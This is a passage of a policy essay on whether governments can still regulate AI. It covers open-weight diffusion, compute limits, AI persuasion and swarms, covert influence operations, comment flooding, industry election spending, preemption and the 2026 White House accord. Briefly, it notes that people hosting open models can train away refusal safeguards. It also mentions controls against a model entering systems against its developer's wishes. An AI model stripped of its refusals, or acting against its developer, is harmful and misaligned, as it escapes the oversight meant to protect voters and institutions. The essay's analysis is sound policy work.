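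Running the file takes far fewer chips than producing it did. Barnett says a few are enough, but the very largest models need more. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. That minimum is under 1% of the 10,000 chips at the bottom of Barnett's range for training. Notebookcheck suggests that a single Nvidia server could load the model, although the server's 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory is slightly less than the size of the file. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI within a year.

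A model that its owner has kept private is also hard to delete completely. Developers train on many machines and save intermediate versions, so copies exist in many places before the model is finished. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could extract the weights by physically measuring the chips, which would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, but he is considering rival states, each of which would want near-certainty that the other had kept no copy. A court dealing with a political consultancy could accept less certainty, because it can question employees under oath, seize servers and punish anyone later caught using a copy.

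Once the developer publishes the weights, even that kind of order achieves little. The developer of a closed model, which customers can use only through the company's own service, can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights. Safeguards trained into the model don't last either. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that this Chinese open-weight model was moderately resistant to publicly available tricks for getting round its refusals, but warned that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. For example, if a developer had trained its model to refuse to imitate candidates, a campaign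 could remove that refusal with further training.

### How long a limit on computation would last

Because use is so hard to police, Barnett's scheme concentrates on training. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so any fixed limit weakens with time. Suppose a model needs *R* times the permitted computation, and the requirement falls by a factor of *f* every year. The model fits under the limit when *f* multiplied by itself once for each year that has passed equals *R*, which gives:

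years until the model fits = log *R* ÷ log *f*

For a model that needs 1,000 times the permitted amount, the answer depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Years until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

The lowest rate is the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023, which covers only the main phase of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and estimates a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A legislature therefore cannot know whether its limit would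 hold for two years or six.

Even cutting the limit on computation to a tenth delays the model by only about two years at the slowest rate and by less than seven months at the fastest.

These rates come from a period when researchers could publish freely and developers could learn from stronger models, partly by training on their outputs. A treaty that restricted research and stopped stronger models from appearing would slow the fall, so the fastest rates are probably too pessimistic for Barnett's full scheme. A single country that limited only training would get little of that benefit.

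Two models show how hard it is to restrict a capability by limiting training computation. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scores 148. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have banned Grok 4 but allowed Kimi K2.5 six months later. Some of the difference may be due to xAI using computation lavishly rather than to progress between the two releases, but the limit would have the same effect in either case.

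A limit on computation would not delay the spread of AI political persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues have already tuned a small open model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, to persuade as well as a leading commercial one. A limit low enough to cover that model would also ban a vast number of harmless ones. Chips were not scarce in that experiment, and a rule on collecting recorded conversations like those the researchers used for training might hinder a would-be persuader more than a rule on computation.

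### Persuasion travels light, and some other capabilities do not

A rough calculation suggests that trying to persuade a whole electorate with AI would not require a data centre large enough for a regulator to find. Suppose a campaign wanted one conversation with each of 75 million Americans, about half the turnout in a presidential election. If each conversation used 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a quarter of them written by the model, the total would be 1.5 trillion tokens. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for paying customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, so the entire campaign would equal less than an hour of its traffic. At the prices most hosting companies charged for Kimi K3, the campaign would cost about $9 million, a twentieth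 of what US campaigns spent promoting AI advertisements in 2026. Getting 75 million people to talk to the model would be harder than paying for the computing.

Surveillance can be easier to withdraw because it needs data as well as software. A government can copy a face-recognition model as easily as a chatbot, but the model can't identify anyone without named photographs and camera footage. The Dutch fraud detector SyRI needed records that public bodies held, so a court could stop it by binding those bodies, whatever happened to the software. A ruler who wanted AI to do the work of an entire civil service would need data centres running day and night. Barnett argues that when a model is dangerous only if run on a great deal of hardware, governments may already monitor the large clusters it needs.

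These capabilities are easier to withdraw, but only if someone other than the ruler can give the order. Barnett's scheme assumes that governments want to restrain AI but might lack the means, whereas a government that uses AI for surveillance has the means and may not want to. His scheme could even make matters worse by gathering the chips in a few places under official supervision, which would help a government that wants to rule without consent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* objects that many such international plans tend to concentrate power and could cede ground to authoritarian regimes, though it still favours trying to acquire the ability to restrain AI. The objection matters more to anyone worried mainly about political control than it does to Barnett.

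### How far open models trail closed ones

When a capability first appears in a closed model, regulators can act through the company that owns the model, but only until an open model matches it. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. Estimates of its length in 2026 range from about two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag between open and closed models. It compares the date of each open model's score on a general index with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Epoch AI's average lag for January to May was four months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about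 as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from the previous December.

The gap looks wider on tests that developers can't study in advance. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. It attributes the difference to developers of open models training, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The gap also varies by task. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI reports that its model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of command-line work but scored ten points lower on a broad exam of expert knowledge. When British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment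 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that with each new era, open models took half as long to catch up with its first closed leader. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The private tests give some reason to prefer this second finding. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their chosen benchmarks.

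The dispute matters less to a legislature than it seems, because even ten months is much shorter than the three years the EU's AI Act took to pass. If a government waits for a closed model to demonstrate a dangerous capability before drafting a rule for its developer, an open model will probably have caught up by the time the rule is finished.

None of these tests measures persuasion, where how far open models trail the best one may not be the right thing to watch. A campaign needs only a model that is persuasive enough, and once an open model reaches that point, later progress by closed models doesn't remove the capability.

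### What a state can still control

It is too late to ban possession of persuasive AI models, because the weights have spread too widely for any state to find every copy by means the public would accept. This has remained true through the two US congressional elections held since Llama 3.1 was released. But possessing a model doesn't by itself influence anyone. To affect an election, whoever has the model must usually rent computers, reach voters and pay for both, and each of these steps can involve a business that the law can regulate.

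Hosting is the step closest to the model. Few people own 64 advanced chips, so most users of the largest open models go through companies such as Fireworks. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through one marketplace. Moonshot relies on this concentration. Its licence requires any business that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can't use such a contract to retrieve a copy from someone who ignores it, but the contract binds firms with revenue to lose. A legislature could require the same firms, for example, to keep records of large customers and cut off those caught running covert campaigns.

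So far, officials have paid more attention to closed models. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently did not cover open ones. This gap is serious for cyberattacks, where the model itself causes much of the damage, but it matters less for political uses because election rules can apply to a campaign whatever model it used.

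Payments can also be traced. The Wesleyan researchers could quantify AI advertising because campaigns buy advertisements from broadcasters and platforms, which can refuse the money or require a label. Rules on conduct apply regardless of the tool. A law against faking an opponent's confession covers a recording made by an open model, a closed one or a human impressionist, and it can take effect years after the tool has spread. It works only against people whom prosecutors can identify and reach, which usually includes a domestic candidate but often excludes a foreign intelligence service.

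These controls are weakest against an operator abroad who runs a small model on private hardware, buys no advertisements and posts from accounts of invented people. The social media platform is the only regulated business involved, because no hosting company sees the traffic and no broadcaster is paid. The platform would have to recognise the accounts as fake before it could act against them.

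## False consensus, distrust of elections and overloaded institutions

A network of invented people could do political damage without changing many votes. Before a legislature can regulate a use of AI, its members have to notice a problem, believe the evidence for it and judge what the public wants. Agencies and courts then need enough time to apply the law. AI could interfere with all of this, and the second premise of the closing-window argument would then hold even if chatbots remain as weak at persuasion as the stealth experiment suggests.

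### How a swarm could fake agreement

The idea of the AI swarm comes largely from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older botnets posted near-identical messages on a schedule, and platforms caught them because the accounts behaved too much alike to be independent.

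Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that could remove this weakness. One operator could run thousands of personas that make local decisions and only occasionally synchronise with a central system. The agents could map a social network, pick out the communities most open to a message and join them. They could imitate each community's slang and post at irregular times, which would get them past detectors that look for copying. They could test many versions of a message and spread the ones people respond to. Finally, they could stay active around the clock for years, slowly shifting how a community talks.

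To fake a consensus, the agents would post the same claim in largely unrelated communities and like one another's posts. Someone who sees the claim in a hunting forum and again in a parents' group may take the agreement as evidence, which would be reasonable if the posters were as independent as they seem.

Majority opinion can be much less reliable when the voices behind it aren't independent. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, without influencing each other. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 20 fake accounts that all back the wrong answer are added, the majority of the 121 voices will be right only about 51% of the time, even though no real person has changed their mind. A legislator who judged public opinion from social media would be misled in the same way, but polls of randomly chosen voters would avoid this problem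 unless the fake accounts had already persuaded the voters.

The evidence for the steps in this account is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI writes posts that readers take for a person's | Shown in experiments |
| Covert campaigns use AI to write posts, articles and forged documents | Documented, with people in charge |
| Agents coordinate and adapt with little oversight | Shown in research systems; a forecast for political campaigns |
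| Faked agreement changes what large numbers of people believe | Inferred from research on how people follow their peers |
| Doubts about election officials or courts make it acceptable to postpone a vote or reject a result | Forecast |

Schroeder and colleagues themselves call the harms to democracy "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, distinguishes true swarms from sets of fake personas that people still largely direct.

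Past campaigns give some reason for doubt. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI would remove. That explanation is only partly convincing, because cheaper labour lets an operator post more but doesn't put the posts in front of the other 99% of users. To reach them, AI agents would have to gain acceptance in new communities, which is one of the abilities that are still only forecast.

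### What covert campaigns did with AI in 2026

The best recent evidence of actual practice is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. It describes one Russian and one Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rates how far such operations spread on a six-point "breakout scale". It rated none above 2 in its first report, in May 2024, according to The Decoder. In the new report it gave the Russian operation a 5, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

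The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Their most far-reaching success was a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The Polish press covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country (NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)).

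The hoax spread widely, but AI contributed little to it. Anyone can send a forged email, and the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had not caused. The high rating reflects a politician's public reaction, not how many people believed the story.

AI helped the Iranians more. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian group would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years earlier. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which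 few people liked or answered. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

The comments most resembled a swarm, and they did worst. OpenAI also finds that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. But OpenAI sees only its own users, so its reports miss operators who run their own models and overrepresent people careless enough to describe their work to ChatGPT. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

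One earlier operation covertly used AI to try to influence the American debate about AI policy itself. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI described banning accounts, probably based in China, that were stirring up opposition to American data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) concluded that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

### The liar's dividend

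Convincing fakes also help people deny things that are real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Once people know that recordings can be fabricated, a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake.

The main attempt to measure it is *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician involved. In some responses, the politician falsely called the story fake, and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or rallied supporters against opponents.

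Schiff and colleagues found that both kinds of lie increased support for the politician among voters of all parties, and that both worked better than apologising or staying silent. The lies did not reduce trust in the media generally, and in one experiment a fact-check eliminated the gain in support. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Their failure against video may not last, because it depends on people believing what they see. The experiments came before AI video was common in campaigns, as it was in the 2026 midterms, so the same test could turn out differently now.

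Real cases give mixed evidence on whether politicians benefit from calling authentic recordings fake. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, dismissed an authentic recording as an AI fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the public's replies and found little trust in his claim. Some people told him he was too unimportant to fake. But the replies also showed more uncertainty than replies to an actual deepfake did, so he may have made some people doubt the recording without convincing them it was fake.

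President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of sight for months when a video of him appeared. The video was real, but *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) reports that soldiers who thought it was fake attempted a coup in January 2019. A president's long illness gives plotters other reasons to act, so doubt about the video can't fully explain the attempt.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, points out that a defendant can benefit from falsely claiming that a recording is fake, even if the judges reject the claim. The other side still has to prove that the recording is authentic, which takes time and experts. This burden would be a bigger problem for an election court than for most courts, because it usually has to rule before the winner takes office. A losing candidate who challenged hundreds of genuine recordings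 might delay the ruling past that deadline, or might leave supporters believing that nobody had checked the recordings properly.

### From a proposed rule to a flooded agency

Filing an appeal or commenting on a proposed rule takes effort, and public bodies have always relied on that effort to keep the volume within what human staff can read. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that AI removes this barrier and calls the result "congested bureaucracy". Suppose a US agency proposes that political chatbots must disclose who pays for them, and an opponent tries to block the rule.

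1. The opponent has a model write 100,000 comments, each in the voice of a different citizen. At the prices hosting companies charge for a leading open model, this costs roughly $1,000.
2. The agency has to accept the comments and answer the significant points in them, or a court may strike down the rule. At five minutes a comment, reading them takes about 8,300 hours, more than four years of one person's work.
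3. The agency turns to a filter. Say 5,000 real people also commented, and the filter catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 5% of the real comments. It discards 250 citizens, and just over half of the 9,750 comments that remain are still fake.
4. To stem the flow, the agency demands longer forms, charges fees or opens a priority channel. Organised groups can cope with these hurdles more easily than individuals can.
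5. The rule comes out late, or reflects a public mood that never existed, or fails in court because staff missed one important objection.

The numbers are invented, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe each of the pressures. They also stress that the flood need not contain anything false or offensive, so training models to refuse harmful requests would not stop it. Checking identities would not fully solve the problem either. If real citizens all use AI to write, the agency can no longer infer from a long, well-argued comment that its sender knows or cares much about the subject.

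Officials have defences against a flood of comments. An agency can use software to group comments that make the same point, and it has to answer each argument only once, however many people make it. In 2017, before modern AI, the US Federal Communications Commission received some 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The fake comments ruined the consultation as a guide to public opinion, but the commission still went ahead with the repeal that December.

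Election offices may be easier to disrupt because they have fewer staff and fixed dates. After the 2020 US election, activists working without AI sent local offices so many public records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move substantial staff time away from running elections. Distrust and overload can feed each other, since people who doubt a count file requests, and answering those requests leaves less time to run the next count well.

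### AI as an aid to public deliberation

The same technology can help officials hear people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that long before AI, comment periods produced masses of repetitive input and very little discussion. They collect experiments in which AI helped. In one, a model suggested politer or clearer wording to people arguing across party lines, and they understood each other better without changing their policy views. In another, a model asked people to explain the reasons for their opinions but supplied no arguments of its own, and their positions became less extreme. Other researchers have used models to find statements that opposing groups already agreed on without knowing it.

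Some of these systems also resist flooding. On Pol.is, a platform for large public discussions, people vote on short statements, and the software maps the clusters of opinion. The platform limits how much each person can contribute and allows no direct replies, so people don't gain influence by writing longer or more forceful comments. A thousand fake voters would still distort the map, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say such platforms need a way to verify that each participant is a real person. They also suggest panels of citizens chosen by lot, which a swarm can't join by volunteering.

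Enríquez and colleagues say these methods work in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably elsewhere. AI summaries tend to leave out minority views, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to show a government what its citizens think. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and people see this flattery as unbiased.

### Whether a legislature has lost the capacity to act

Legislators can be fooled about who is writing to them. Kreps and Kriner, who warned of mounting mistrust in 2023, had earlier sent tens of thousands of emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. The legislators answered both kinds at nearly the same rate. But legislators who are misled about their mail can still pass laws. They don't have to answer every letter before they vote, and they can learn what voters want from polls, meetings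 and elections.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the strongest claim of permanent damage. In his account, AI-driven media keep governments busy with one visible crisis after another, until they lose the experts who could plan ahead. Once their capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than they will spend. His simulation reaches that point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual remedies. These figures follow from equations that assume the decline feeds on itself, and Sahoo did not fit the equations to the history of any real legislature.

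The cases above support the claim that cheap fakes and mass submissions make it slower and more expensive for institutions to find out what is true and what people want. None of them comes close to meeting the three conditions for a closed window. The Gabonese coup attempt failed, the American commission completed its repeal, and Maricopa County held its next elections. In the Peruvian hoax, a politician reacted to a false story, but no parliament lost any powers.

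That burden would show up in agencies and election offices well before it disabled a legislature. Officials could measure it by recording how many staff hours each consultation takes, how long rules wait between proposal and adoption, and how often courts send a rule back because the agency overlooked a comment. If those figures rose as AI-written submissions increased, the regulatory window would be narrowing for rules that depend on agencies, even while the legislature could still pass them.

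## Political influence of AI companies and dependence on their products

A legislature can know what voters want and still fail to regulate an industry. As the industry grows, it has more money to spend on elections, and its executives get easier access to officials. Voters, employers and the state also come to depend on it for jobs, tax revenue and savings. Voters who notice political money working against their wishes, as it often does, can punish the politicians who benefit. But economic dependence changes what voters want, because people whose wages or pensions would suffer under a rule have good reason to oppose it. Barnett likewise rates company influence as reversible and economic dependence as difficult to reverse.

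### Election spending in 2026

In the 2026 US midterms, AI executives and investors funded super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. A few years earlier, the industry had played almost no part in campaign finance. The writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Advertisers spent almost six times that amount on Senate races in two weeks of autumn 2026.

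Most of the money came from two networks with opposing positions on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

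A company that favours regulation is still trying to influence its future regulators, and it may prefer rules that cost its rivals more. But an industry that funds both sides of the debate over regulation is less likely to keep the issue off the political agenda.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Public First spent even more for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's opponents of regulation did not gain an ally in that seat. But they may have frightened other legislators, who saw a co-author of an AI law lose after the industry attacked him.

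The table shows the two networks' spending in that primary and in five general-election races. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
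| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Neither network did well enough in close races to seem able to decide elections. In South Carolina, the money may even have hurt Graham, because her opponent used it to nickname her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

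The results are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the losers would probably have lost anyway. The midterms went badly for Republicans generally, and groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). White also found that AI and crypto groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI money.

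Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending in safe seats can't change who sits in Congress, but the winners know who supported them. It also improves a group's win record. White's *Election results* reports that AI and crypto groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, which is less impressive given White's finding that these groups prefer to back near-certain winners.

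Sledge traces the method behind AI companies' election spending to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies. The method doesn't require AI, so the companies' spending is mostly an ordinary problem of money in politics, which voters and campaign-finance law can address.

### Access and economic dependence

Campaign filings leave out a good deal of influence. Rouhandeh notes that his totals exclude nonprofits that need not name their donors. They also miss the personal connections a company can gain by hiring former officials. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Someone who has just run part of a government department knows its officials and how it makes decisions. The hire does not prove that OpenAI gained any particular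 favour.

Several levels of government depend on the AI industry. Towns that host data centres can gain jobs, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. According to Rouhandeh, the Trump administration has bet its economic platform on AI and tied Republicans in Congress to the industry's success. States also compete for the industry. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that the exemption will cost close to $3.3 billion. A state that gives up so much revenue to attract an industry will be reluctant to admit later that it made a bad bargain.

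People who have never used a chatbot still have a stake in the AI industry through their savings and pensions. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Legislators who watched savings and pension funds fall after an election will expect a similar reaction to a strict law. Such losses are an example of Collingridge's control cost, and voters can see them on their account statements. But the fall is also evidence against the idea that the industry had already captured Congress, because investors who believed that would have had much less reason to care who won. Other news may have moved prices too, so the $2.5 trillion is at best a rough measure of what investors feared from regulation.

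Economic dependence also makes some AI activities much harder to restrict than others. A law that halted large training runs would threaten chip makers, builders and shareholders, but almost nobody would lose income from a law against secretly steering a chatbot's users towards a candidate, because few customers pay for that service. Dependence is therefore a serious obstacle to the kind of scheme Barnett wants and a much smaller one to narrow rules on political use. Narrow rules could still fail if companies lobby against AI regulation as a whole, or if legislators never consider them separately from broader restrictions.

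### The fight over preemption

An industry that had won over Congress could cancel rules in every state at once through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

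President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to withhold money from states, including broadband grants. The White House said it would spare laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The order relied on lawsuits and grants because a president cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

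Six months later the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld money under the order, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The threat did not stop the states. Their legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. By October the dispute had reached the courts, where Colorado's law became the test case, in the account of Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

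In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a milder proposal. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce those federal standards (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

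Supporters of preemption want one national rule because a developer normally builds one model for the whole country. If states make conflicting demands, the developer has to meet the strictest of them everywhere or sell different versions. Trump argued that conflicting state rules were too risky for an industry that drives the economy and competes with China. Trahan's office said that transparency and audit standards should be federal because the federal government could implement them better.

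The argument is reasonable where state laws conflict, but the main state safety laws have so far been similar. Illinois built on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, and all three concern developers' plans to prevent a catastrophe. A company that complies in one state has done much of the work of complying in the others, though the burden could grow as more states legislate. The argument about China depends on whether publishing a safety plan slows a developer enough to matter, and neither Trump's order nor the draft gave evidence that it does.

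Critics of the draft fear that it would block state legislatures, the only ones that have acted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said it would turn the existing minimum standards into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. Collingridge's advice to keep several options open also favours leaving the states free, since fifty legislatures can try different rules and copy the ones that work. The draft's expiry date preserves some of that flexibility because Congress would have to decide again, but three years is a long time when open models match closed ones within months.

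The draft would not override state laws on how people use AI, so bans on deceptive deepfakes in campaigns would probably survive. It would override part of a California law on watermarks, which help people recognise AI-made content. A state probably could not require developers to check whether training had given a model hidden political aims. The federal duties would not fill that gap, because the draft defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage to property, and a model that swung an election without causing such harm would fall outside the definition.

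In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed neither proposal by early December, and Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms. In 2025, supporters of preemption asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI and offered almost nothing in return, whereas both 2026 drafts include federal rules in exchange for preemption.

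### The White House accord

While Congress negotiated, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quoting the White House statement).

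By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

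The accord is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by missing a deadline. If one of the six had no auditor on 1 January, the White House could criticise it publicly or threaten legislation, but no court could fine it for breaking the accord. A company that falsely told investors it had complied might face a fraud claim under existing law, but it could avoid that risk by openly leaving the accord. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Legislators had already written stronger versions of both ideas before the accord existed, in the Illinois bill, which would make an audit compulsory, and the House draft, which includes daily penalties.

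Enforcement therefore depends on the administration's willingness to embarrass companies on which it has staked its economic record. This arrangement is weak, but it may still have some value. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. If the companies have hired auditors by then, a law requiring auditors will cost them little, and they will find it harder to call the law unworkable. But the accord could also delay legislation by giving reluctant legislators a reason to wait.

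Even full compliance with the accord would do little about AI-enabled control. The promised controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which guards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. They would not stop a company from using its model for political ends, because the model would be doing what the company wanted. An outside auditor might discover this by chance, but the accord's published deadlines don't require anyone to look for it.

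### Whether the window is closing or opening

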